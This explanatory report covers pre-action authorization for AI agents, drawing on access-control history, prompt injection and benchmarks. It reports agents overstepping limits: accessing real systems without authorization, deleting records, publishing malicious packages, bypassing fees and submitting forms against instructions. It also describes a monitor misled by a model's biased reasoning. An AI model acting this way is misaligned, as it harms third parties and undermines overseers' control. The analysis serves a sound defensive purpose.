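# Out-of-band, pre-action authorization for AI agents

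## AI agents, tool calls and the basics of access control

Out-of-band, pre-action authorization means that before an AI agent acts, a party it does not control decides whether the action may go ahead, and the decision travels over a channel the agent cannot alter. An agent is a language model together with the software that lets it call tools and act over many steps, for example to search a mailbox or move money. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Without such authorization, the agent's own model decides whether its instructions cover the next step, and proceeds if they do. This is faster and uses fewer resources, but agents sometimes exceed their permissions.

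Most of the ideas are older than language models. Designers of shared computers in the 1960s and 1970s had to decide what a program could do on a user's behalf when nobody could vouch for the program, and their terms still apply to AI agents.

### One payment, step by step

Suppose the owner of a joinery firm tells an agent to pay the timber merchant's latest invoice, for 4,200 euros. The agent's software adds this instruction and descriptions of the available tools to the model's context, the running text from which the model produces its output. The model first outputs a request to search the mailbox. The software runs the search and adds the results, including the invoice, to the same context. The model then uses all of this text to produce a second request, such as `make_payment(account="0071", amount=4200)`.

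This is a tool call, a structured request by the model to run a named operation with given arguments. It is only text, and no money has moved yet. Ordinary program code has to pick it up, find the tool with that name, check that the arguments have the right form (an amount should be a number) and run the tool. The tool attaches a credential, in this case a secret key that the bank issued to the firm, and sends the order. The bank checks the key and pays.

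Somebody or something could decide about permission at six points along the way.

| Point | What a decision there can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the agent | Whether it has a payment tool at all | Every particular payment |
| Inside the model | Whether this payment fits the owner's instruction | Whether a misleading document has skewed the model's answer |
| Between the tool call and the tool | Whether this account and this amount are acceptable | Anything the tool does beyond its stated arguments |
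| The credential | What the key can do at the bank, up to what limit | Whether a payment within the limit is the right one |
| The bank | Whether the key is genuine and the funds suffice | What the owner asked the agent to do |
| After the payment | Whether to dispute it | The payment itself |

Common software is weakest on the third row. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines the public code of three toolkits for building agents (LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit) to see what each does by default between the model's tool call and the side effect. All three let a developer choose which tools the agent gets, but none then compares the values in a call with a policy and refuses the call when the policy does not cover them. LangChain looks the tool up by name, usually validates the shape of the input, and runs it. Stripe's toolkit has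 a list of allowed actions and any limits set on the key, but within those limits it forwards the model's amount, currency and customer unchanged. Developers can add a check or a human confirmation themselves, so the finding applies to the defaults in particular versions of the code, not to every product built on them. Checking the form of the arguments is no substitute for checking their values against a policy, because a thief's account number is as well-formed as the merchant's.

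### Ability, permission and authority

When the bank checks the key, it learns who is asking. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), call this authentication: verifying the identity of whoever makes a request. To authorize, in their glossary, is to grant a principal access to certain information, and for agents the word has to stretch to operations such as payments. The two come apart easily. A perfectly authentic request from the firm's own agent may be one that nobody at the firm has allowed. (Their "principal" is any entity in the system that can receive authorizations, which could include the agent's own account. The narrower sense given above, the party for whom the agent acts, is the more useful one with agents.)

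An agent's ability is what it can actually do, whether or not it is allowed to. With a payment tool and a live key, the joinery's agent can empty the account. A permission is a policy entry that allows a specific operation. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) warn against inferring permission from ability, because the tools available to an agent determine only what it can invoke.

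Authority is broader than permission. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) defines a program's authority as all the effects it may cause, either on things it can access directly or through other programs it may legitimately deal with. If an agent has no payment tool but can write to a bookkeeping program that pays every bill it receives, the agent has no permission to pay but still has considerable authority over the firm's money. An audit that checks permissions one at a time will miss this indirect authority.

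This report also uses two more terms from Zhou and Zhang's survey, "grant" and "approval". A grant gives an agent part of the principal's authority, for stated operations under stated conditions. An approval is explicit consent to one operation, or to widening the grant, from someone entitled to give it. The owner's instruction about the invoice is a loose grant because it doesn't specify an account or a maximum amount.

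### Least privilege and the reference monitor

Security engineers usually trace two rules to Saltzer and Schroeder's paper. The first, least privilege, is that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. Miller and Shapiro use Solitaire to show what happens when a system doesn't follow this rule. The game needs only a window, mouse clicks and perhaps one file for a saved game, but on an ordinary operating system it can do everything its user can, including reading the user's email.

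Agents make least privilege harder to apply, because nobody knows their steps in advance. The joinery's agent might read the one invoice on the firm's own machine, or it might send the whole mailbox to an outside document service. Both plans get the bill paid, and they need very different permissions. Zhou and Zhang therefore apply the rule earlier, to the choice of plan. Let $\Pi_q(g)$ be the plans that reach goal $g$ with at least quality $q$, let $A(\pi)$ be the permissions that plan $\pi$ requires, and let $G$ be the permissions available under the current grant. The agent should look for a plan

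$$\pi \in \Pi_q(g) \quad \text{such that} \quad A(\pi) \subseteq G,$$

and, if the search finds none, it can propose a specific widening of the grant, settle for a reduced result or ask what the principal wants. Trimming the permissions of a plan already chosen does not achieve the same thing. Every permission on the list may be indispensable to a needlessly intrusive plan.

The second rule is complete mediation, which requires a check on every access, not only when the program starts. The component that does the checking dates from slightly earlier. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) was written for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine. The concern was a malicious user with a legitimate account, whom defenses around the system would not stop. The study recommended a reference monitor, which compares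 every reference that a program makes to data, devices or other programs with a list of what its user may do. The list comes from outside the monitor, and "an external authority" authorizes the references. The monitor must be tamper proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for analysts to test completely.

The study applied these requirements to a Honeywell machine of the time. The hardware provided a kind of monitoring by confining each program to its own area of memory, but it failed the second requirement because it suspended the confinement whenever the operating system did work on the program's behalf. The design still fell short if the operating system itself was counted as the monitor, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to test completely.

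A language model that judges its own tool calls falls short of a reference monitor in three ways. Text in its context can change its judgement, nothing forces it to judge each call before making it, and no one can exhaustively test a network with billions of parameters. A model with these limits could still judge nearly every call correctly.

The study states that Anderson's idea works only if the system knows who its users are and something else protects the communications between them and the machine. If an agent can write the message "the owner approves" itself, even a flawless monitor will allow the payment.

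### Lists, capabilities and ambient authority

The rules that a monitor enforces fit in a grid, the access matrix, with a row for each subject that acts and a column for each resource. For the joinery it might look like this:

| | Supplier register | Mailbox | Bank account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | read, change | read, send | pay |
| Bookkeeper | read, change | none | view |
| Agent | read | read | pay |

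A system can store the grid by column, so that each resource keeps an access-control list of who may use it and how, or by row, so that each subject holds its own set of capabilities. In security, a capability is an unforgeable token that names an object and carries the right to use it.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that access control lists and capabilities are not equivalent, although many people in the field thought they were two ways of storing the same information. With access control lists, a program must refer to a resource by a name, which anyone can learn, and the system separately checks whether the program may use the resource. A capability of the kind used in real capability systems both identifies the resource and gives the program the right to use it.

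Systems that look up rights by name tend to produce what Miller and colleagues call ambient authority, which a program exercises without selecting it. They compare this to a world of doors without keys, where each door opens automatically for anyone allowed through. In Unix, for example, a program asks to open a file by giving its name, without presenting a credential, and the request succeeds or fails.

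Miller and Shapiro illustrate the difference with two Unix commands that copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, `cp` receives two file names, and it needs all of the user's access to the file system to open whatever files the user might name. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens the two files first and passes only those to `cat`. (On real systems, `cat` also runs with the user's full authority, but it doesn't need it.) An agent that holds the firm's bank key and takes account numbers from text is like `cp`.

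### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the standard case of ambient authority going wrong, which Hardy calls a nearly true story. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, kept a compiler (a program that translates source code for the machine) in a directory called SYSX. Anyone running the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare also wanted the compiler to gather statistics on how people used the programming language and write them to a file called (SYSX)STAT, so it gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX.

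The billing records were also in SYSX, under the name (SYSX)BILL. A user learned the name and supplied it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which found that the compiler had its license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Every component worked as designed. The user lacked permission to write to BILL, but the compiler had it as a side effect of an unrelated job. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources, its user and its license, with no way to specify which to use for each file.

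Changing the compiler did not solve the problem. It could not refuse to write in other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there, and it could not refuse to write in SYSX, because some users might have legitimate access to it. Refusing BILL by name would have left the other sensitive files in the directory exposed. Tymshare then added a system call that let a program declare which of its two authorities it was using, but soon found applications that needed more than two. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they included fourteen Boolean operators.

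Capabilities solve this problem. The compiler holds one capability, for STAT, and uses it when it writes statistics. A user who wants debugging output hands over a capability for the destination file. This user has no capability for BILL to hand over, and knowing the file's name isn't enough to get the compiler to write to it. Miller and colleagues caution that the deputy must still use each capability only for the purpose for which it was supplied. A program that tries every capability it holds until one works can be confused again.

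### How an agent becomes one

A language model reads its instructions and any documents it is given as one stream of text, so a sentence in a document can act as a command. Exploiting this is called prompt injection. The Record, a security news site, gives the example of a CV with hidden text that tells a screening system to approve the candidate. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) groups prompt injection with older attacks, such as those that mix malicious code into ordinary database entries. The telephone network once had the same weakness because it carried control signals and voices on the same line. People could whistle commands to the switch until AT&T moved the signals to a separate channel, an arrangement engineers call out-of-band signalling.

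Models have had no equivalent fix. Developers try to detect injected text, mark data as data, and train models to prioritize proper instructions. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) believes these methods all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) recommends thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The weakness may never go away completely, according to the warning quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*.

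Suppose the joinery receives a forged email saying that the timber merchant has changed banks. The model's tool call now contains the forger's account number. The tool exists, the arguments are well-formed and the key is genuine, so the payment goes through. The forger had no power over the firm's account, but supplied the destination to an agent that had been given that power for another purpose. The billing file was misused in almost the same way.

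Mellafe Zuvic tested a version of this with a mock payment system. LangChain's normal process let through a tool call that replaced a merchant's payout account with an attacker's. A separate check, which compared the account with a list the operator had drawn up beforehand, blocked the same call. Mellafe Zuvic wrote the bad call by hand, so the test shows how the software handles such a call, not how often models make one. In a companion benchmark, when injections were disguised as part of the task, twelve cheaper models attempted the unauthorized action in 60 per cent of trials on average, and fifteen flagship models did so in 19 per cent.

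Programmers could rewrite the compiler in Hardy's case to keep its two authorities apart, but a language model has no separate places to keep them. A label reading "this part came from the owner" is more text in the same stream. The Record reports that the traditional cures for confused deputies do not apply to language models. That seems right about the model but too pessimistic about the agent as a whole, because the software around the model can still hold the authority in separate pieces. If that software holds only a capability to pay a particular merchant at the registered account, a forged account number in the model's output has no effect, whereas a capability to pay anyone would give no protection. *DelegateGuard* (2026) takes this approach, drawing on capability systems and the confused-deputy problem to define a boundary at which an agent's proposed action can be stopped.

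Zhou and Zhang distinguish evidence from authority, as such a boundary requires. The firm's supplier register can establish which account belongs to the merchant, a detail the owner's grant left open. An emailed request for payment to a new account would require a different grant. The model may need to consider both the register and the email, but only someone entitled to widen the grant can approve the emailed request. Restricting the answer to a safe format, such as a bare "yes", does not make it an approval if its source has no right to approve.

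### Five questions in one phrase

In authorization, the issuer is the party whose decision creates a grant or an approval. At the joinery, the issuer could be the owner, the bookkeeper, or whoever wrote a payment rule last year. It cannot be the sender of the invoice, and whether it can ever be an agent is disputed.

Authorization is "out-of-band" when the request for permission and the answer travel over a channel outside the agent's reach. The agent's reach includes everything it can read, write or control, such as its context and tools, the machine it runs on, the chat window and any stored credentials. A confirmation on the owner's phone qualifies, unless the agent can also operate the phone.

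"Pre-action" means that the decision must reach the enforcement point, the component that allows or blocks the operation, before the operation takes effect. An owner who reads a log the next morning will be able to identify the forger's account, but the log will not bring back the 4,200 euros.

The phrase does not specify exactly what the decision covers, though this matters a good deal. If the owner has approved "paying the timber merchant", an agent can present that approval along with the wrong account number. Approval to pay 4,200 euros to account 0071 for this invoice leaves much less room for such a mismatch.

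It also doesn't specify how long a decision lasts. The owner could approve each invoice separately or give a standing permission that covers all the merchant's future invoices. By the time the agent uses that permission, the merchant may really have changed banks, or a second agent may already have paid the invoice.

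## An agent's own judgement that it may act

An agent has permission for a payment if someone entitled to decide has made a grant that covers it. The agent believes it has permission if its model, working from the text in its context, classifies the payment as covered. The agent can believe it has permission when no grant covers the payment, or fail to recognise a grant that does.

| | The agent believes it may pay | The agent believes it may not |
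|---|---|---|
| It has permission | It pays, correctly | It refuses or asks needlessly |
| It lacks permission | It oversteps | It stops, correctly |

An agent that relies on its own judgement acts in both cases in the middle column. With an outside check, it acts only if the check also agrees. The check can be wrong too, but the agent then oversteps only if both its own judgement and the check fail. Suppose the model wrongly judges that it may act in 5 per cent of the cases where it may not, and the check wrongly agrees in 5 per cent. If the two errors are unrelated, the agent oversteps in 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent, of those cases. If the same forged email misleads both, the figure can be as high as 5 per cent, the same as without the check. A second check also adds needless refusals. If the model and the check each wrongly refuse 5 per cent of legitimate payments, again independently,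 nearly 10 per cent are blocked.

The word "believes" is imprecise when applied to a language model, because what the model writes in its reasoning, what it answers when asked, and what its actions presuppose can all differ. When Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, investigated several incidents in 2026, its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. For authorization, what the model's actions presuppose matters most, because the tool call moves the money.

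### The case for an outside decision

The argument against relying on an agent's own belief that it may act has three premises. The agent forms the belief from text that other people can write, the belief comes from the same system that the permission is meant to constrain, and nobody else can check the belief at the moment of action. If all three hold, the belief is a poor basis for making a payment, even if it is usually correct.

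The forged email about the timber merchant's bank account is an example of the first premise, and a fixed list of approved accounts would have defeated it. But people can make mistakes when they write rules. If the bookkeeper mistypes a digit in the supplier register, the outside check will approve the wrong account every time. Careful organisations make mistakes too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated monitors that flagged faulty training tasks, and human reviewers who dismissed some of the flags as false alarms, so the faulty tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. The outside check still has an advantage, because only someone with access to the register can put a wrong digit in it, and anyone at the firm can look for the mistake before the next payment, whereas a forger needs only the firm's email address. This advantage disappears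 if the bookkeeper copies account numbers from emails into the register.

The second premise is familiar from bookkeeping, where one person prepares a payment and another signs it. A model has no use for the firm's money, but its training rewards finishing tasks, so it is badly placed to decide that it must not finish one. The evidence below partly supports the view that better training produces better judgement, and at some point a second check would cost more than it saved. If an agent wrongly paid one invoice of 4,200 euros in every million, the expected loss would be less than half a cent per payment, too little to justify the owner confirming each one by phone. But a forger chooses which cases the agent sees, so an error rate measured on ordinary invoices is a poor guide to how the agent will handle invoices written to deceive.

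An outsider checking the agent's belief that it may act can see, at the moment of action, the tool call and perhaps the model's written reasoning, which may leave out what drove the decision. But the agent often knows more than the outsider. Suppose the merchant sends an invoice, then emails to say that the delivery was short and a corrected invoice will follow. A rule about accounts and amounts would allow payment of the first invoice. An agent that had read both messages would hold the payment, even without a rule for the case.

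This is a good reason to keep the agent's judgement, but it doesn't follow that the judgement should be enough. An outside decision can leave the agent free to refuse, to ask and to choose among permitted plans. Its "no" can usually stand alone, while its "yes" needs support from elsewhere. (Even a "no" can be expensive, as a firm that misses a tax deadline will find out.)

### Belief in the law of agency

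Lawyers have dealt with agents who exceed their instructions for far longer than software engineers have. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006) is an influential summary of American law on people who act for others. Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority when, at the time of acting, the agent "reasonably believes, in accordance with the principal's manifestations to the agent", that the principal wishes the act. At first sight, this rule undermines the distinction between permission and belief, because it makes authority depend partly on what the agent believes.

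Suppose the owner tells a human bookkeeper to settle up with the timber supplier, and the bill includes a delivery charge that the owner privately meant to dispute. If nothing the owner said or did suggested this, a bookkeeper who pays the whole bill has acted with actual authority, even though the owner did not want the charge paid. The bookkeeper's belief that the owner wanted the whole bill paid is part of what makes the payment authorized.

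The rule has two limits, which matter more for software than the rule itself. The belief must accord with the principal's "manifestations", meaning what the principal has expressed in words or conduct. A forged message in the owner's name isn't a manifestation, however convincing it looks. The belief must also be reasonable, so an agent's certainty that it has authority isn't enough. In a dispute, a court decides whether the belief was reasonable, usually long after the act.

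A third limit is that a principal can authorize only what they have the right to permit. The owner can authorize the bookkeeper to spend the firm's money but cannot authorize anyone to read the merchant's private accounts. A reasonable belief that the owner wants those accounts read would not make reading them permissible. In the Anthropic incidents, discussed later, the people who set the task likewise had no right to grant access to the systems that the models entered.

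The law can give weight to a human agent's belief that he or she may act because human agents have wages, reputations and assets to lose, and because a court can often order compensation. A comment elsewhere in the *Restatement* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents in the legal sense. An AI agent can still be given a loosely worded grant of authority, which it has to interpret. But its interpretation must therefore start from something the principal expressed, and someone other than the agent must be able to reject it. Pre-action authorization allows that rejection to happen before the agent acts, for example before money leaves an account.

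### Measuring how often agents overstep

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with a user who asks an agent to look through her inbox and suggest which messages she could archive or delete. The agent returns a sensible list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted some promotional emails, which she had not asked it to do. She has lost nothing of value. The paper starts with this case because most safety tests look for harm and would find nothing wrong with it.

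Their benchmark, AuthorizationBench, measures such overstepping directly. Every task has an authorization contract

$$\mathcal{A} = (I, C, O),$$

where $I$ is the principal's instruction in ordinary language, $C$ is a set of completion criteria, any one of which is enough to count the task as done, and $O$ is a set of out-of-authorization actions, specific things that the instruction did not cover. A language model acting as judge reads the record of each run and decides separately whether the agent met a criterion in $C$ and whether it did anything in $O$.

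In one example, the principal asked an agent to diagnose a compilation error and allowed it to consult a forum. Reporting the correct fix satisfies $C$, and posting on the forum through the principal's account is in $O$. The agent posted a reply containing sensitive code and then reported the correct fix. The run therefore counts as both complete and out of authorization, although a test of results alone would have recorded a success.

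The agent's judgement had some basis, since "consult" could stretch to asking a question, as forum users often do. But a post is made in the principal's name, and the principal may be unable to take the code back once strangers have read it. Zhang and colleagues count the post as a violation whether or not it does any damage. A check outside the agent would only have to distinguish reading a forum from posting to it, and hold any post until the principal agreed to it, without settling what "consult" means.

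The study used 286 tasks. Of these, 44 were based on real cases of overstepping found in forums, news reports, policy documents and research papers, and the other 242 were variations with a different setting, stakes or source of pressure. The study ran every task with four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3), at low and high reasoning effort, in three harnesses (the software that turns a model into an agent), for a total of 6,864 runs. Nothing in the test environment blocked the forbidden actions, and every task could be completed without them. A simulated principal was available throughout but replied only when the agent contacted it.

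With $N$ runs, the overstepping rate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{run } i \text{ contains at least one action in } O_i\right],$$

and it came to 19.2 per cent. The best combination of model, effort and harness overstepped in 10.5 per cent of runs and the worst in 26.6 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues read too much into the figure when they infer that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what they authorized. Every task was derived from a case in which an agent had already overstepped, and every task includes some pressure to overstep again, so the rate applies to tasks with difficult boundaries, not to the average task. The rate also leaves out some violations, because an agent that overstepped in a way missing from $O$ was counted as well behaved.

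The boundary of a request was occasionally unclear. A human annotator agreed with the judge on 97 of 100 runs. In one disagreement, the principal had asked the AI agent to send some performance dates to a booking agent. The AI agent also included the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. The annotator thought this went beyond the request, but the judge considered it harmless context. Any outside check would have the same difficulty interpreting that instruction.

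Agents overstepped in 19.1 per cent of completed runs, almost exactly the overall rate, so completing a task was no evidence that an agent had stayed within bounds. Some agents overstepped without completing the task. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, was asked to find a quarterly target in its workspace, but it searched outside the workspace, read a private finance file and ran out of steps.

The comparisons within the benchmark say more about judgement than the headline rate does.

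| Comparison | Overstepping rates | Statistical result |
|---|---|---|
| Low against high reasoning effort | 19.3% and 19.1% | No significant difference (p = 0.77) |
| Benign pressure against malicious injection, 87 matched pairs of tasks | 23.5% and 17.6% | Significant (p = 0.002) |
| Action causes direct harm against no direct harm, 91 matched pairs | 17.9% and 20.8% | No significant difference (p = 0.12) |
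| Agent consulted the principal before finishing against did not | 14.0% and 21.6% | Significant (p < 0.001), but only an association |

More reasoning did not reliably reduce overstepping, which suggests that haste was not the main cause. Overstepping fell by up to 5.9 percentage points in some combinations of model and harness and rose by up to 5.6 in others, but none of these changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The choice of model mattered more, with average overstepping rates ranging from 15.4 to 23.7 per cent. The harness could also matter. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 14 per cent of runs in two harnesses and 18.9 per cent in the third, so what looks like a model's judgement depends partly on the software around it.

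The result on benign pressure changes the first premise somewhat. Ordinary circumstances led agents to overstep more often than attacks did, although hostile documents are the usual worry and the benchmark includes direct commands from attackers and forged approvals. The ordinary circumstances were a vague instruction, an old directive that no longer applied, a permitted route with more steps than the forbidden one, and a colleague without authority who made an extra favour sound reasonable. Perhaps developers have trained models to recognize attacks and paid less attention to these situations, but the study doesn't test this explanation. A filter that looks only for attacks would have missed much of the overstepping.

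### When agents ask first

Agents contacted the principal before finishing in 31.8 per cent of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 did so most often, in 45.6 per cent of its runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often, in 8.3 per cent. After the researchers adjusted for model, harness, effort and domain, the odds of overstepping were still about 40 per cent lower in runs where the agent asked a question.

Zhang and colleagues rightly warn against concluding that asking makes agents behave. Some tasks may make the boundary obvious, which would make an agent more likely both to ask and to stay within it. The adjustment also left out the type of pressure in the task. In addition, the simulated principal was more reliable than most real ones. It never got tired, never changed its mind, and had instructions to refuse every action on the forbidden list, whereas a busy owner might say yes just to stop the messages.

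The agents in the 14.0 per cent contacted someone who would have given the correct answer, and still overstepped. Some may have asked about one thing and gone wrong on another. The researchers had also deliberately left the forbidden route open, so nothing in the environment enforced a refusal. An agent that asks permission and then decides for itself what the reply allows is still relying on its own judgement.

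### Real systems taken for part of an exercise

Benchmarks use invented accounts and data. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organisations' systems. It found a fourth in August. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and the prompts set no limits on where they could look.

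Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. An internal research model lost its target when the test machine shut down, and broke into an unrelated system while looking for the target. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered a third party's system after its own target became unreachable.

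Anthropic's view of these events changed over six weeks. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed them mostly to the faulty set-up. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and it was arguably reasonable for them to believe it. A month later, Anthropic also cited two faults in the models themselves. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model may have interpreted new evidence in whatever way let it keep its original belief. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. By September, Anthropic was calling the first fault "biased reasoning", and it regretted having based strong claims about Claude's beliefs on what Claude said it believed.

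That correction supports the third premise well. Anthropic took weeks to decide that the stated beliefs were unreliable, even though it had the complete transcripts, the models themselves and tools for examining their internal activity. Nobody approving a single tool call could investigate that thoroughly.

Opus 4.7 comes closest to simply mistaking its own belief for permission. Anthropic's researchers paused the transcript at various points and questioned the model. In 89 per cent of answers it said that the company was real, and in 75 per cent that it was authorized to access the company's system. It justified this by saying that the system was reachable from the exercise and had the right name. When the researchers then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not. When they replayed key moments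 without prompting it about the matter, its reasoning questioned ownership or authorization in only 1.5 per cent of reruns.

In agency-law terms, the model may have correctly inferred what its principal wanted, since the prompt was an open-ended instruction to attack. It was still wrong about having permission, because Anthropic could not authorize access to someone else's system.

The same model did respond to information about permission. In the unmodified replays it acted against the real system about 69 per cent of the time. Evidence that the company was a long-established business barely changed the rate, to about 67 per cent. A notice on the system that access was not permitted reduced it to about 23 per cent, mostly actions that read data without changing anything, and a firm message in the user's turn reduced it to zero. These results suggest that giving an agent more information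 can improve its judgement, but the influence of a website notice is also a concern because attackers can write notices too.

Mythos 5 had a different problem. It could recognise evidence of a real system, but it had committed to a plan and interpreted what followed in light of that plan. When separate copies of the model looked at each tool result from the incident in isolation, they judged 79 per cent to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly identified incoming evidence as real in about 1 per cent of its actions. Anthropic also found weak signs of unexpressed doubts in the model's internal activity, but treats these as inconclusive.

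Reminders lost much of their effect within a few turns. The researchers inserted a message stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of replays when this message was the last thing in the context, in 55 per cent after one further turn of its own activity, and in 40 per cent after three. A limit that exists only as text in the context can lose influence as the agent writes more, whereas a limit at an enforcement point applies equally to every tool call.

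The biased reasoning also affected a second language model, an offline monitor. It flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers showed it only the actions, the results and the user's messages, it flagged about half. This is the case of related errors described at the start of the section, and it matters for any scheme in which models approve other agents' actions.

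Some evidence supports relying on an agent's judgement. The internal research model recognized that it was attacking a real company, declared the system out of scope and stopped without anyone telling it to. In July Anthropic took this as a hopeful sign. But when the researchers replayed the run from that point, the model backed off in only 5.5 per cent of attempts. When they gave it explicit permission to abandon a broken task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of finding its target gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 had judged its situation correctly at the start. It tried to abort the task, failed because of a fault in the surrounding software, and tried seven more times before the run ended. People had built a test from which the agent could not withdraw, which illustrates the objection that those who set the limits are fallible too.

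Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", a recommendation that follows from the difference between belief and permission. If a model is told it has no access and that turns out to be false, it has to work out what that implies, and these models did so badly. An instruction not to access the internet still applies if the connection is open.

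### How far better training helps

Mythos 5 behaved unusually badly, and later models do better. In a simulated version of the exercise, where the only solution was outside the permitted scope, Anthropic recorded severely harmful actions in 82 per cent of runs with Mythos 5, 31 per cent with Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent with Claude Mythos 5.1. In other tests, models were given coding tasks that they could not complete without probing or breaking the boundary of their test environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in none. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the absolute rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give. The newer models took severe actions only when they stated, correctly, that the environment was fake.

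The objection that better-trained judgement overreaches less is therefore correct but incomplete. Mythos 5 came to be worse through a choice between two versions that Anthropic had trained. One had practised on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, where the only rewarded response was to accept failure. The other had not, and its training also penalized unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers removing those practice tasks a mistake. An owner who installs the joinery's agent cannot see that kind of trade-off, and the next version of the model may make a different one.

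Better beliefs may not be enough either. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran a separate test in which Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access. The model tried and failed to get malicious code into a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, by Kumari, reports that the model often acknowledged the risk of harm and carried on, even after investigators told it repeatedly that its targets were real people with no part in the exercise. In replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models.

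This appears to conflict with one of Anthropic's September results, in which a single unmistakable statement that a server was on the public internet stopped Mythos 5 from publishing its package by the original route in every replay. The settings differed, and both findings can be true. Together they suggest that correcting a model's belief only sometimes changes what it does, so it would be hard to base a payment system on such corrections. Anthropic had disabled its usual safeguards for all of these tests, and it thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to attack anything.

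### Working around a restriction

The incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, are milder and closer to ordinary work. Models were filling in forms, looking up data and answering questions on live websites, some of them belonging to government agencies. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the company calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that when the model could not finish a task as given, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping. For instance, an unreleased research model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. Mythos 5 twice obtained public data without paying the fee that the agencies charge, treating its technical ability to reach the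 data as sufficient grounds to do so.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, was instructed to stop before the final submission of a form. It submitted several times because it wrongly predicted that one more confirmation page would follow. It had interpreted the limit on its permission correctly but misjudged what its action would do. Judging whether an act is permitted requires both, so interpreting the instructions correctly was not enough. An enforcement point that held every submission for approval would have caught the error regardless of what the model predicted.

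While performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, the same model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The tip claimed that the sender had seen someone matching the description, though the page described no suspect. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that the model was producing sample content and not trying to deceive anyone. The model's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms.

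The agent's judgement failed in a case that no rule covered, which is where judgement is supposed to help. The rules were also the wrong kind, because a list of forbidden acts allows whatever its writer forgot. A list of permitted acts, such as reading pages and drafting text, would have stopped the tip, though it would also have blocked some harmless steps.

The police department's systems marked the tip as spam when it arrived on 18 July, and nobody acted on it. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, in transcripts that had been available all along. *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* (Ghaffary) quotes the company's assessment that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It also reports that the US administration now requires AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models.

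Anthropic's remedies mostly don't change the models' judgement. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, the company dropped some tests, moved others offline, heavily restricted what models can do with some of its web tools, and built software that detects and blocks this kind of behaviour.

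## Who may issue a permission

Software that blocks an agent's action either applies a decision that somebody made earlier or asks somebody to make one now. The decision counts as outside authorization only if whoever makes it is independent of the agent and entitled to decide.

An issuer is independent if the agent can change the decision only by requesting a different operation. The agent always chooses the operation, but the issuer also considers other information, such as rules, records and explanations. The less of that information the agent writes, or copies from text that strangers sent it, the more independent the issuer is. An issuer is entitled to decide if it controls what the operation would affect, or if whoever controls that has delegated the decision to it.

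An approver can be independent of the agent without having authority over the action, and vice versa. The timber merchant is outside the agent's control and would approve the payment, but has no authority to release the joinery's money. The joinery's owner has that authority, but isn't deciding very independently if they see only the agent's account of the merchant's new bank details.

| Candidate | How the agent could influence the decision | What the candidate can give |
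|---|---|---|
| The user who sets the task | By describing the action misleadingly | Only what the user controls |
| The owner of the resource | In the same way, if the agent presents the request | Access to that resource |
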